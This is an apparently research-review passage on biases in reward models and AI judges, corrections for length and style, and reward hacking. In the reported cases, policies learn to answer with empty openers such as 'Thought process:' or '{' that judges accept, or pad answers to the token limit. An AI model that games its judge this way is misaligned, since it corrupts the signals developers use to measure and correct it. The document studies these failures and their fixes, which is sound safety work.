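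Training improved the model by the voters' standards, raising it 11 places. The published ranks don't show whether the judge exaggerated this improvement or already overrated the original model. Before SimPO, the judge rated the model about level with AlpacaEval's baseline, while voters ranked it 36th. The gap therefore existed before this training, though Google's own training could have produced it in a similar way.

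Another possibility is that the reward model and the judge favor the same traits. If both score clear explanations higher than the average voter does, a policy can win on AlpacaEval by explaining things clearly. When Meng and colleagues ranked the Llama model's training answers with ArmoRM instead of an earlier reward model, its win rate rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. The win rate doesn't show whether ArmoRM was a better guide to quality or merely matched GPT-4 Turbo's preferences more closely.

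The same Llama model shows how a win rate can make a small advantage look large. Training doubled its win rate on AlpacaEval but barely changed its score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 models grade answers from 1 to 10. That score went from 6.9 to 7.0 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and from 8.1 to 8.0 with GPT-4. A win rate measures how reliably a judge prefers one answer over another, not how much better the answer is, so a slight improvement on nearly every prompt could produce this result. But MT-Bench has only 80 questions and may have missed a larger improvement.

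Human rankings are biased too. Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini by 12 places, more than the nine places separating the Gemma model from AlpacaEval's baseline. Voters who like formatting may have helped the Gemma model too, in which case the gap in substance is even larger. Or they may have helped more stylish competitors even more.

The evidence suggests that GPT-4 Turbo rated the Gemma model much higher relative to other models than voters did. Preferences shared by the judge and the reward model probably contributed to this gap, but nobody has separated the effect of style from the effects of prompts and content.

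### Leaderboards in 2025 and 2026

Developers can also optimize a model for human votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena, by then called LMArena. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena added the public version and revised its policies. The same month, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended style control to emoji and emotional tone.

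The site, now called Arena, still ranks models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to human votes. According to its *FAQ*, it adds features to that model to control for style. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that corrects human votes for length, Markdown and loading time.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that its web search leaderboard, unlike some others on the site, has used votes uncorrected for style by default since August 2025, because style affects votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, the site added corrections for two biases in votes cast partway through conversations. Voters favored the answer on the left, and models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies.

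Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, uses signals beyond votes, such as file downloads, retries and users' expressions of disapproval. In October, Arena replaced its fixed rules for detecting an agent's failed commands with an AI judge, because the rules had counted some correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. This judge's task is much narrower than choosing the better of two answers, so length and formatting should influence its decisions less.

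Researchers still use Arena-Hard to check policies trained against a judge. Its second version uses GPT-4.1 as the default judge and Gemini 2.0 Flash as the baseline for creative writing. But the benchmark is not a dependable safeguard. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy that rivalled frontier models on it, and in other experiments policies that had learned to hack their reward kept their Arena-Hard scores.

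## Subtracting length and style from the reward, 2023–2026

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena correct for length after training, so their corrections affect only a model's ranking. Developers can also correct the reward that a policy learns from. This is harder to do well, because the policy can gain reward by exploiting any error in the correction.

### A fixed charge for length

The simplest method subtracts a charge for length from every score:

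corrected reward = reward − α × length

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) set the length penalty α to 0.001 per character, so an answer of 2,000 characters lost 2 points. The effect of this penalty depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score gap between good and bad answers was 3.65 points for one reward model in the Skywork series and 20.2 for another. An extra 1,000 characters would lower an answer's score by 1 point, which is more than a quarter of the smaller gap but only about a twentieth of the larger. When Huang and colleagues applied the penalty to 33 reward models, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.29 to 0.21, and some models ended up biased toward short answers.

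The right length penalty can also change during training. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *ODIN* that the covariance between reward and length shifts as the policy's answers change. They tried several length penalties in their runs and got better answers at a given length, but the penalty was one more setting to tune. A stronger KL penalty also limited length, but it kept the policy close to its starting point, so its answers improved less. Singhal and colleagues had tried other changes to PPO in 2023, such as leaving out overlong answers and rescaling the reward, but Chen and colleagues report that none of these stopped answers from getting longer.

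### Estimating the charge from the scores

A regression can estimate how much a reward model pays for length. Suppose it gives four answers to one prompt these scores:

| Answer | Words | Score | Adjustment for length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 4.0 | +1.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 200 | 6.0 | +0.4 | 6.4 |
| C | 300 | 5.0 | −0.4 | 4.6 |
| D | 400 | 7.0 | −1.2 | 5.8 |

The average answer has 250 words and scores 5.5. Multiplying each answer's difference from the average length by its difference from the average score, then adding the products, gives 400. Dividing that by the sum of the squared length differences, 50,000, gives a slope of 0.008 points per word. Subtracting 0.008 for each word above 250, and adding it for each word below, changes the ranking from D, B, C, A to B, D, A, C. B now ranks first because it scored well for its length.

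Huang and colleagues used a more flexible version. They estimated the typical reward at a given length by fitting a line to the answers closest to that length, giving the nearest ones the most weight and reducing the influence of outliers. They then subtracted the estimate from each answer's reward. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 scores took 30 seconds on one processor.

It reduced the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.29 to 0.02. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by about 2.9 points on average, and the largest decline was about 1 point. But the shorter answer is the correct choice in 60% of RewardBench's pairs, so a reward model can gain accuracy there by favoring short answers. The best results came from subtracting 1.4 times the estimated length effect, which would leave a typical reward model with a preference for brevity. Some of the gain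 therefore probably comes from favoring short answers rather than from better judgment.

The same method can correct for formatting. When Huang and colleagues used the number of headers, lists and bold passages instead of length, accuracy rose by 1.9 points. Correcting for length and formatting together raised it by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone. They suggest this is because the two features overlap, which their method doesn't account for.

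They also trained policies with DPO. A reward model scored five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became a training pair. The table shows AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rates for two of the four combinations of policy and reward model they tested.

| Reward used to choose the pairs | Llama-3-8B: win rate, average characters | Gemma-2-9B: win rate, average characters |
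|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.9%, 1,967 | 47.0%, 1,521 |
| Original reward | 41.0%, 2,438 | 62.8%, 2,365 |
| Fixed charge | 48.4%, 1,996 | 67.5%, 1,491 |
| Regression | 50.5%, 1,858 | 69.5%, 1,798 |

Both corrections removed most or all of the growth in length and raised the win rate. The fixed penalty achieved about three quarters of the improvement, so this simple method works well when the size of the penalty happens to suit the reward model. Training with the original reward also lowered the Gemma model's average score on eight standard benchmarks from 63.7 to 55.3, and the corrections reduced this loss. GPT-4 Turbo's preference for formatting may still have affected the win rates.

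### When longer answers really are better

The regression can't show whether a reward model is biased or fair. Suppose the user in the example above asked for a thorough explanation, and the four scores measure quality perfectly. The slope is still 0.008, and the correction still puts B above D. It also moves A, the worst answer, above C.

Huang and colleagues' method assumes that longer and shorter answers are equally good on average. They acknowledge that this can fail for particular prompts, such as a set that always asks for concise answers, and they add a setting to adjust the correction's strength. Choosing that setting requires knowing how much of the slope reflects real quality. If 0.5 of the 0.8 points per 100 words reflects quality and 0.3 is bias, subtracting the full 0.8 replaces a 0.3-point bias toward length with a 0.5-point bias against it.

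Under the covariance rule, weak optimization leaves the average length of a policy's answers to a prompt unchanged if the corrected reward has no covariance with length among the reference policy's answers to that prompt. This is good if the answers were already about the right length, but a policy that starts out too brief won't learn to write more, even where its users need more.

Using one slope for all prompts can also make the correction favor long answers when it should penalize them. Suppose two answers to a factual question have 50 and 100 words and score 7 and 8, while two essays have 500 and 550 words and score 5 and 6. Within each pair, the longer answer scores one point higher. Across all four answers, though, longer ones tend to score lower, so a regression on the pooled data would show a bias against length, and correcting for it would increase the reward for long answers.

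Fein and colleagues found signs of this problem when they tested Huang and colleagues' correction on five reward models, each choosing the best of 64 answers to a prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04 when answers to all prompts were pooled, but rose from 0.10 to 0.12 among answers to the same prompt. On grade-school mathematics, the correlation among answers to the same question also rose slightly, and the share of chosen answers that were correct fell from 62.1% to 61.2%. The correlation within prompts matters more than the pooled one for best-of-N sampling and GRPO, because both compare answers to the same prompt.

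### A second output to absorb length

ODIN removes length while the reward model is being trained. A reward model normally ends in a single "head", a set of weights that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. ODIN has a quality head and a length head, and it learns to predict people's choices from the sum of their scores. An extra training loss separates them:

|correlation of quality score with length| − correlation of length score with length

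This loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score is uncorrelated with length and the length score is perfectly correlated with it. Another loss keeps the weights of the two heads from overlapping. After training, developers discard the length head and use only the quality score as the reward.

Chen and colleagues trained the reward model ODIN on about 22,000 human comparisons. Its rewards had a rank correlation with length of 0.01, compared with 0.42 for an ordinary reward model, while accuracy on held-out pairs fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Accuracy dropped from 86.8% to 82.4% on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and rose from 39.3% to 45.4% on pairs where they had chosen the shorter one.

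These figures also imply that ODIN still favored longer answers more than people did. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combined with the accuracies, that share implies that the ordinary reward model chose the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN probably kept some of this preference because its loss measures the correlation between length and reward across answers to many different prompts, which can be zero even if the longer of two answers to the same prompt usually scores higher.

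ODIN produced better policies. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a small chatbot, with PPO and with a simpler algorithm called ReMax, then compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. GPT-4 generally rated the ODIN policies higher, even though the researchers had used more computing power to tune the alternatives, which included a length penalty and a cap on the reward. Eight college students also preferred the ODIN policies at each of the three lengths tested. The human ratings make this some of the best evidence for any of these corrections, but each comparison used only 60 prompts, and the instructions told the students to value brevity.

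### A length term inside DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the correction into the training objective. Suppose the reward behind the labels includes an unwanted bonus of α per token. The policy should then be optimal for the reward without that bonus:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) × exp( (r(x,y) − α × length) / β )

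Solving for r as in ordinary DPO gives the difference in reward between the preferred and the rejected answer:

β × difference in log(π/π_ref) + α × difference in length

DPO adjusts the policy until this total fits the labels. Suppose the labels imply a reward difference of 1.0, α is 0.002, and the preferred answer is 200 tokens longer. The length term supplies 0.4, so the policy has to supply only 0.6. If the preferred answer is 200 tokens shorter, the policy has to supply 1.4. The policy therefore learns less from preferences for longer answers, which length could explain, and more from preferences for shorter ones. As with a fixed penalty, someone has to choose α, and setting it too high trains the policy to be brief.

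A later variant, *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), instead changes how an answer's likelihood enters the objective. It reports 10–40% shorter outputs and better performance, especially in reasoning. But Rafailov and colleagues still saw overoptimization when they corrected for length in their DPO runs, with quality declining late in training.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

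Fein and colleagues' method doesn't require a formula for how reward depends on length. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took correct solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and had a language model rewrite them to be much longer. They averaged the activations for the long versions, subtracted the average for the short ones, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave a direction p that represents verbosity. For each new answer with activations h, they removed the part that lies along p:

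h − (p·h) p

If the vectors had two numbers instead of thousands, with p = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (2, 1), then p·h would be 2 and the corrected activations would be (0.8, −0.6). The reward head then scores the corrected activations as usual.

The researchers tested how often five reward models preferred a correct solution to an incorrect one. The table shows two of them.

| Reward model | Short correct solution: before, after | Long correct solution: before, after |
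|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |
| AllenAI's Llama-based model | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |

DeBERTa had seemed to recognize long correct solutions, but once the researchers removed its preference for length, it did slightly worse than chance. The AllenAI model had the opposite bias and often rejected correct solutions because they were long. The three Skywork models in the test were also biased against length. The developers of these newer models had selected training data to eliminate a preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

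Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a harder successor to RewardBench, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the correction. On this benchmark, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the AllenAI model. The rise is consistent with reducing a bias against length, but it also shows that the method doesn't make every reward model neutral.

Removing a direction worked for hedging too. Starting a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" had reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 23 points. After the correction, the average penalty was close to zero, and accuracy on RewardBench2 didn't change. Other biases were harder to remove. Correcting the tendency to agree with users also reduced agreement with users who were right. All five reward models also slightly favored or disfavored the writing styles of particular language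 models, and the researchers found no single direction that captured these preferences.

Fein and colleagues did not train a policy on the corrected rewards. When the reward models chose among 64 answers to each mathematics question, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the other four changed by at most 0.2 points. A policy trained on the corrected rewards might exploit a bias that remains, or shift to another feature, as Lamparth and colleagues found in their training runs.

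### Averaging several reward models

Unlike the corrections described so far, averaging the scores of several reward models doesn't require developers to know which feature to remove. It works well against errors that the models don't share. Suppose each of five reward models has learned an accidental bonus or penalty for a stock phrase, with a typical size of 0.2. If these errors are independent, their average has a typical size of 0.09. At β = 0.05, a bonus of 0.2 raises the phrase from 10% of answers to 86% at the optimum, while a bonus of 0.09 raises it to 40%. But if all five models give the same bonus of 0.2, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the phrase still reaches 86%.

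Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles in reinforcement learning and in choosing among sampled answers. Ensembles were less prone to overoptimization than single reward models. They worked better when their members were pretrained with different random seeds than when only the fine-tuning seeds differed. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted even with the more varied ensembles, because all the members made similar errors. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the average reward of an ensemble is biased, training converges to the policy that is optimal for that biased average.

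Averaging the scores of several reward models is especially unlikely to remove a preference for length. If people chose the longer answer in two thirds of the training pairs, every reward model trained on those pairs learns from the same skew. Models trained on the same small set of labels also share its accidental patterns. AI judges from different companies share some biases too, so a panel of judges has the same weakness.

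### Four strengths of correction

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested directly how a policy responds to an imperfect length correction. Their reward came from a critic rather than an AI judge. A critic is a network that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict the policy's reward. They trained one to predict whether answers to mathematics problems would be correct, froze it, and used its score as the only reward for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

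The critic was biased against long answers. Among answers to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, its score correlated with length at −0.43. In an early run that trained on the raw score, answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points.

The researchers estimated the bias by using an answer key to measure how the score changed with length, separately among correct and incorrect answers. This avoids the main flaw of a simple regression, which would also remove the legitimate part of the relationship, since long answers in these data were wrong more often. The researchers then trained four policies on the score with different amounts of correction. They expressed the strength of each correction as its spread within a group of eight answers, divided by the score gap between correct and incorrect answers.

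| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in answer length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35.2% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4.2% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +12.8% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +33.6% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Accuracy was measured on AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the initial policy scored 21.2%. The policy gained reward by writing less when there was no correction, and by writing more under the strongest correction, which corrected for the whole estimated length effect. The estimate was imperfect, and the policy exploited the remaining error.

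Interpolating linearly between the middle two results suggests that a strength of about 20% would have kept length steady. But the researchers could learn this only by training the policies, and a different policy or critic might need another value. Each setting had one run, some runs were longer than others, and sampling error alone can reach 2.6 points in a single evaluation, so the small differences between the lower peaks mean little. The changes in length, however, are large and follow a clear order.

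The strongest correction produced both the highest peak accuracy and the lowest final accuracy. By the end of that run, 97% of training answers reached the token limit, and a typical answer stated its result 68 times, up from about two at the start. A version with group-relative advantages reached the limit sooner, which is consistent with GRPO's tendency to amplify small differences.

Adding a threshold solved this. The policy received a reward of 1 if the corrected score exceeded about 0.52 and 0 otherwise. Making a passing answer longer or shorter can't raise its reward, so most of the incentive to exploit the remaining bias disappears. In three runs of more than 300 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. Peak accuracy averaged 25.7%, well below the 29.2% from the strongest correction but about the same as the 25.0% from ordinary training with the answer key.

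The threshold still needed the length correction. With a threshold on the raw score, answers became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points, presumably because shortening an answer could still raise its score above the threshold. Even with both, the reward gradually passed too many incorrect answers. The share of answers that passed exceeded the share that were correct by at most 1 point at the start, but by about 5 points by step 300.

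A threshold suits mathematics because an answer is either right or wrong. For an essay or medical advice, it would give a barely acceptable answer the same reward as an excellent one. If all the answers in a GRPO group passed, their advantages would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from that prompt.

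## Stock opening phrases that judges accept as answers, 2025

In 2025, researchers found that some judges accepted responses that contained no answer, and that a policy could learn to produce such responses almost exclusively. Corrections for length and style address a different problem, in which judges score real answers slightly too high or too low.

A collapsed training run led Zhao, Liu and colleagues to discover that judges accept stock opening phrases as answers (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). Their policy was Qwen2.5-7B, which had only been pretrained, and they trained it on 30,000 questions with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received each question, the policy's response and a reference answer, then output YES (a reward of 1) or NO (0). During the run, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and the KL divergence surged.

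The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with "Thought Process:" and nothing more, and another 3% with "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of the policy's responses correct.

The run had a KL penalty, but with a β of 0.01 it was too weak to prevent this. Even if the reference policy wrote the bare phrase only once in a million responses, the penalty for writing it every time would be just 0.14. A policy that answered half the questions correctly would gain 0.4 in average reward by switching to a phrase the judge accepts 90% of the time. The run also normalized its rewards, which would have widened the gap between the gain and the penalty.

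Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported a similar failure two months earlier in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They checked answers to mathematics problems with a fixed rule and sent only the rejected ones to a small judge. After about 450 steps, the training reward surged, while the reward measured by GPT-4o, their gold standard, later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single "{" or a long string of gibberish. The researchers had fine-tuned this judge for the task, and it was more accurate than the original model on a fixed test set, but the policy did not exploit the original in the same setup.

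### Ten responses with no content

Zhao and colleagues tested how common the flaw was by submitting ten responses with no content to a range of judges. The responses were a blank space, a period, a comma, a colon, three English openers, and the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. The questions came from five test sets, two on general subjects and three on mathematics, ranging from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME competition. The table gives false positive rates, first for four of the responses on MATH, a set of high-school problems, and then for all ten responses across all five sets.

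| Judge | Blank space | ":" | "Thought process:" | "Let's solve this problem step by step." | All responses and test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 92% | 92% | 89% | 70% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 70% | 87% | 88% | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 29% | 10% | 22% | 43% | 15% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 58% | 54% | 24% | 45% | 12% |
| General-Verifier (fine-tuned for judging) | 67% | 8% | 55% | 3% | 10% |
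| OpenAI's o1 | 9% | 6% | 11% | 15% | 6% |

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal that a judge accepts stock opening phrases as answers. Qwen2.5-72B was right 94% of the time on VerifyBench, a public benchmark for judges that compare responses with a reference, and it agreed with people almost as well as GPT-4o did.

The flaws can also depend on the exact wording. On AIME problems, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" 87% of the time and "Solution" 0.1% of the time. On grade-school problems, GPT-4o accepted "Solution" 40% of the time but "The solution" only 8%. Rates also varied by subject, with Claude 4 Sonnet averaging below 1% on one of the general sets and 28% on AIME.

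### Bigger judges, reasoning and votes

Larger judges were not reliably harder to fool. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, had the lowest false positive rate, but its verdicts on ordinary answers agreed poorly with people's. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, dropped at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. This pattern may be peculiar to Qwen2.5, because Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters both had rates of about 80%.

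The researchers then tried two changes. In one, the judge reasoned step by step before each verdict, and the majority of five verdicts became the final one. In the other, the judge gave a direct verdict but was given only the response and the reference answer, without the question. The table shows average false positive rates for the ten responses.

| Test set | Qwen2.5-72B: direct, reasoning and votes, no question | Qwen2.5-7B: direct, reasoning and votes, no question |
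|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51%, 5%, 5% | 9%, 35%, 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62%, 35%, 50% | 15%, 24%, 2% |
| GSM8K | 88%, 96%, 0% | 13%, 88%, 0.7% |
| MATH | 79%, 81%, 3% | 22%, 52%, 6% |
| AIME | 54%, 38%, 0% | 4%, 4%, 0% |

Reasoning and voting helped the larger judge on general questions but made the smaller one much worse overall. The test doesn't separate the effects of the two techniques, but we can't expect voting to fix a consistent error. Taking the majority of five independent votes lowers a 20% chance of wrongly accepting a response to 6%, but raises an 80% chance to 94%.

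### Why a judge might accept an empty response

Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges solve the problem themselves, compare their own answer with the reference, and overlook the response. They saw Claude 4 do this occasionally and other models do it rarely. Removing the question partly tested this idea, since a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't seen, and false positives on mathematics nearly vanished. But removing the question also reduces the task to comparing two texts, which could reduce false positives for other reasons. On NaturalReasoning, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted half of the empty responses without seeing the question.

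With reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 88% of empty responses on grade-school problems, 52% on high-school problems and 4% on competition problems. This fits well with the explanation that the judge approves whenever its own solution matches the reference, because it solves fewer of the harder problems. A stronger test would check whether the judge accepts empty responses on exactly the questions it can solve.

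Direct verdicts are harder to explain this way, because the judge has no room to work through the problem first. Qwen2.5-72B had to reply YES or NO immediately and still accepted "Solution" on 91% of AIME problems.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a misleading response has more chances to influence a judge that writes out its reasoning than a discriminative judge, which they define as one that outputs its verdict directly. They trained a policy against a discriminative judge called xVerify, and the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. But the general-purpose judges in the first table also gave direct verdicts, so this format alone does not protect a judge. It seems more likely that xVerify is robust because it was fine-tuned to classify answers as right or wrong, which Huang and colleagues also mention.

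A simpler possibility is that judges saw few empty responses in training and so never learned to reject them. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would explain why adding such examples to the training data works so well.

### Teaching a judge to reject first sentences

Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 existing training examples, each with a question, a response, a reference answer and a verdict. They sampled 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini solve them step by step, and kept only the first sentence of each solution. Such a sentence might describe the task, such as finding a median, without giving the answer. They gave all 20,000 sentences the verdict NO and checked that none of the ten test phrases was among them. They then fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data.

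The two repaired judges accepted the ten responses 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average. Their highest acceptance rates for any one phrase on any one test set were 2.9% and 5.4%. On ordinary answers, they remained about as accurate as a judge trained only on the original 160,000 examples.

That judge, which also started from Qwen2.5-7B, had a false positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 12.6% before fine-tuning. Most of the improvement therefore came before the researchers added any first sentences, though a change of prompt may have contributed. The verdicts in the original data came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that failed in the collapsed run. Its flaw apparently didn't carry over to the fine-tuned judge, presumably because it had labelled few empty responses.

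The sentences added in the repair are openers, and so are most of the test phrases, so the results don't show how the judges treat other kinds of empty response. The researchers suggest studying phrases that usually come at the end of a solution, such as those that signal self-checking. They also didn't train a policy against the repaired judges, so they didn't test whether optimization would find remaining flaws. *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025) found other strings that still misled a repaired judge on about 2% to 10% of questions, although none of its training runs collapsed with a different judge hardened by similar fine-tuning.

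### Judges from 2026

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested newer models on 471 mathematics problems. With the same prompt, Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" as an answer to 86% of them, Qwen3.6-35B to 3.2%, and Qwen3.8-27B to 1.5%. Qwen3.8-27B, the newest, had no serious weakness to any of the 14 types of response they tried. But Qwen3.6-35B accepted a lone "{" on 85% of the problems, even though its prompt included an instruction to reject nonsense.

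This prompt also left out the question, so the Qwen2.5-7B result shows that leaving it out does not reliably fix the problem. It also shows that acceptance rates can depend heavily on how the rest of the prompt is written.

### Narrow loopholes and mild preferences

A judge that accepts a stock opening phrase as an answer rarely makes this error on ordinary answers, but makes it almost every time the phrase appears. A preference for length or bold type is much weaker but affects a large share of answers. The stock reassurance in *Constitutional AI* probably reflects one of these milder preferences, because it usually accompanied a real reply.

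The two kinds of error need different tests. If a judge prefers answers with bold type 55% of the time, a tester needs about 400 pairs to put that preference two standard errors above chance. Ten questions are enough to expose a phrase that the judge accepts 88% of the time, but only if the tester thinks to try that phrase.

A judge's preference for length affects the policy from the first training step, while a loophole has no effect until the policy happens to write the phrase that triggers it. Suppose a phrase initially appears in one response in 10,000 and training raises its odds by 5% per step. It takes about 95 steps to reach 1% of responses, which a developer could easily miss, and only another 95 to reach half of them. This is one way a run can look healthy for a long time and then collapse.

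In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude that a judge's false positives become exploitable only if the policy can produce whatever triggers them. They group the "Thought Process:" run with several similar collapses and an experiment with a planted "Certainly" trigger. Openers are probably easy for a policy to find, because it already writes them at the start of real solutions and only has to stop there.

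Lyu and colleagues turned this idea into a prediction. They define a loophole's exposure as the expected number of times per training step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the phrase × false positive rate

In one experiment, the policy wrote "{" in 2.46% of its responses, and the judge accepted it 69% of the time. With 256 responses per step, its exposure, the expected number of accepted responses per step, was about 4.3. The judge accepted "Thought process:" more often, at 86%, but the policy wrote it in only 0.66% of responses, for an exposure of about 1.5. The policy exploited "{" first. In all 12 main runs in which a policy exploited the judge, it started with the loophole that had the highest exposure. That loophole also had the highest false positive rate in only six of those runs.

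This may also explain why the policy in Huang and colleagues' experiment exploited the more accurate judge. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned version accepted "{" on 63% of problems, while the original accepted it on 13%.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Most other responses in a group fail on these problems, so GRPO gave an accepted "{" about 2.6 times the advantage it gave one on easy problems.

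The main limitation is that the researchers had to fine-tune the policy on data containing the phrases. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and just 19 of 174,760 responses from the original model matched any of the 14 types. Control runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation within 300 steps. Larger models may find loopholes that nobody has listed.

Blocking a single phrase may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the phrase that a policy had exploited first, but this delayed the exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy began exploiting another phrase. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, describes a case where a broader check worked better. An agent in training had learned to insert increasingly complex code into its outputs, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept them. Adding a general style check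 stopped this.

### Rules against praise and self-justification

Developers can also write rules against stock phrases before a policy learns them. Kimi K2, a large open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, judged its own responses to open-ended tasks by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics. To prevent reward hacking, its developers included a rule that a response must not begin by complimenting the user or the question. Another rule prohibited explaining why the response is good or how it fulfilled the request. For tasks with explicit instructions, the developers used a separate check to detect responses that falsely claimed to have followed them.

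Both rules target text that a policy can attach to almost any answer without improving it. They cover a whole type of sentence, so rewording "Good question!" shouldn't get around them, but a judge still has to recognize each violation. The effect of the rules is unknown because the developers did not publish a comparison with and without them.

The developers acknowledge that their scoring may favor confident answers even when a question is ambiguous or subjective. The rules against self-assessment also discourage disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong", and another part of the rubric rewards a single, clear answer. A policy trained this way could lose reward for expressing justified doubt.

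## Random and systematic errors compared in training, 2025–2026

A judge that accepts "Thought process:" as an answer can ruin a training run, yet several studies report that training still works when a large share of the rewards are wrong. Differences in the type of error explain most of this conflict. The studies where training still worked added errors at random, and a policy can't learn to trigger random errors.

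### Training with 40% of the rewards reversed

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, using a rule that rewarded answers matching the key. They then reversed the rewards on a random share of the questions, giving wrong answers 1 and right answers 0. Accuracy on MATH-500, a standard test set, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the questions reversed. With 50% reversed, the model failed to learn.

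This tolerance depends on the model. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the questions. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B still performed reasonably well on mathematics with spurious rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing meaningful from them.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues suggests why. They ignored the answers and gave the policy a reward of 0.025 each time it wrote one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a maximum of 1. Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%. The researchers conclude that Qwen could already reason before reinforcement learning, which mostly brought out that ability. If so, the 72% it reached with noisy rewards is weak evidence of how much it learned from them, although the failure at 50% shows that it needed some signal.

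The phrase reward is also a clear example of systematic error. Accuracy later declined because the policy kept revisiting its reasoning until it hit the length limit, sometimes after finding the right answer. The researchers had added a repetition penalty, but the policy avoided it by reasoning from several viewpoints.

### Why random errors only weaken the signal

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain the tolerance for noise with a single number:

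J = true positive rate − false positive rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for one that guesses at random, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

Suppose the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, and a share a of the policy's answers are right. Then

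average reward = a × TPR + (1 − a) × FPR = FPR + J × a

The first term is constant, so it doesn't affect what the policy learns. The second rises with accuracy whenever J is positive, so random errors shrink the reward for improving but don't change its direction. Reversing 40% of the rewards gives a J of 0.6 − 0.4, or 0.2. Reversing half gives a J of 0, which fits the failure at 50%.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average advantage of right answers then exceeds that of wrong ones by

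J / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the average reward. Gupta and Joshi's survey gives error rates for an AI judge on MATH-500, measured by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. The judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, so J is about 0.50. If its errors were random and half the policy's answers were right, q would be 0.587 and the gap 1.02, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. The policy would learn about half as fast. If only 10% of its answers were right, the gap would be 1.03 against 3.33, so noise slows learning more on hard problems.

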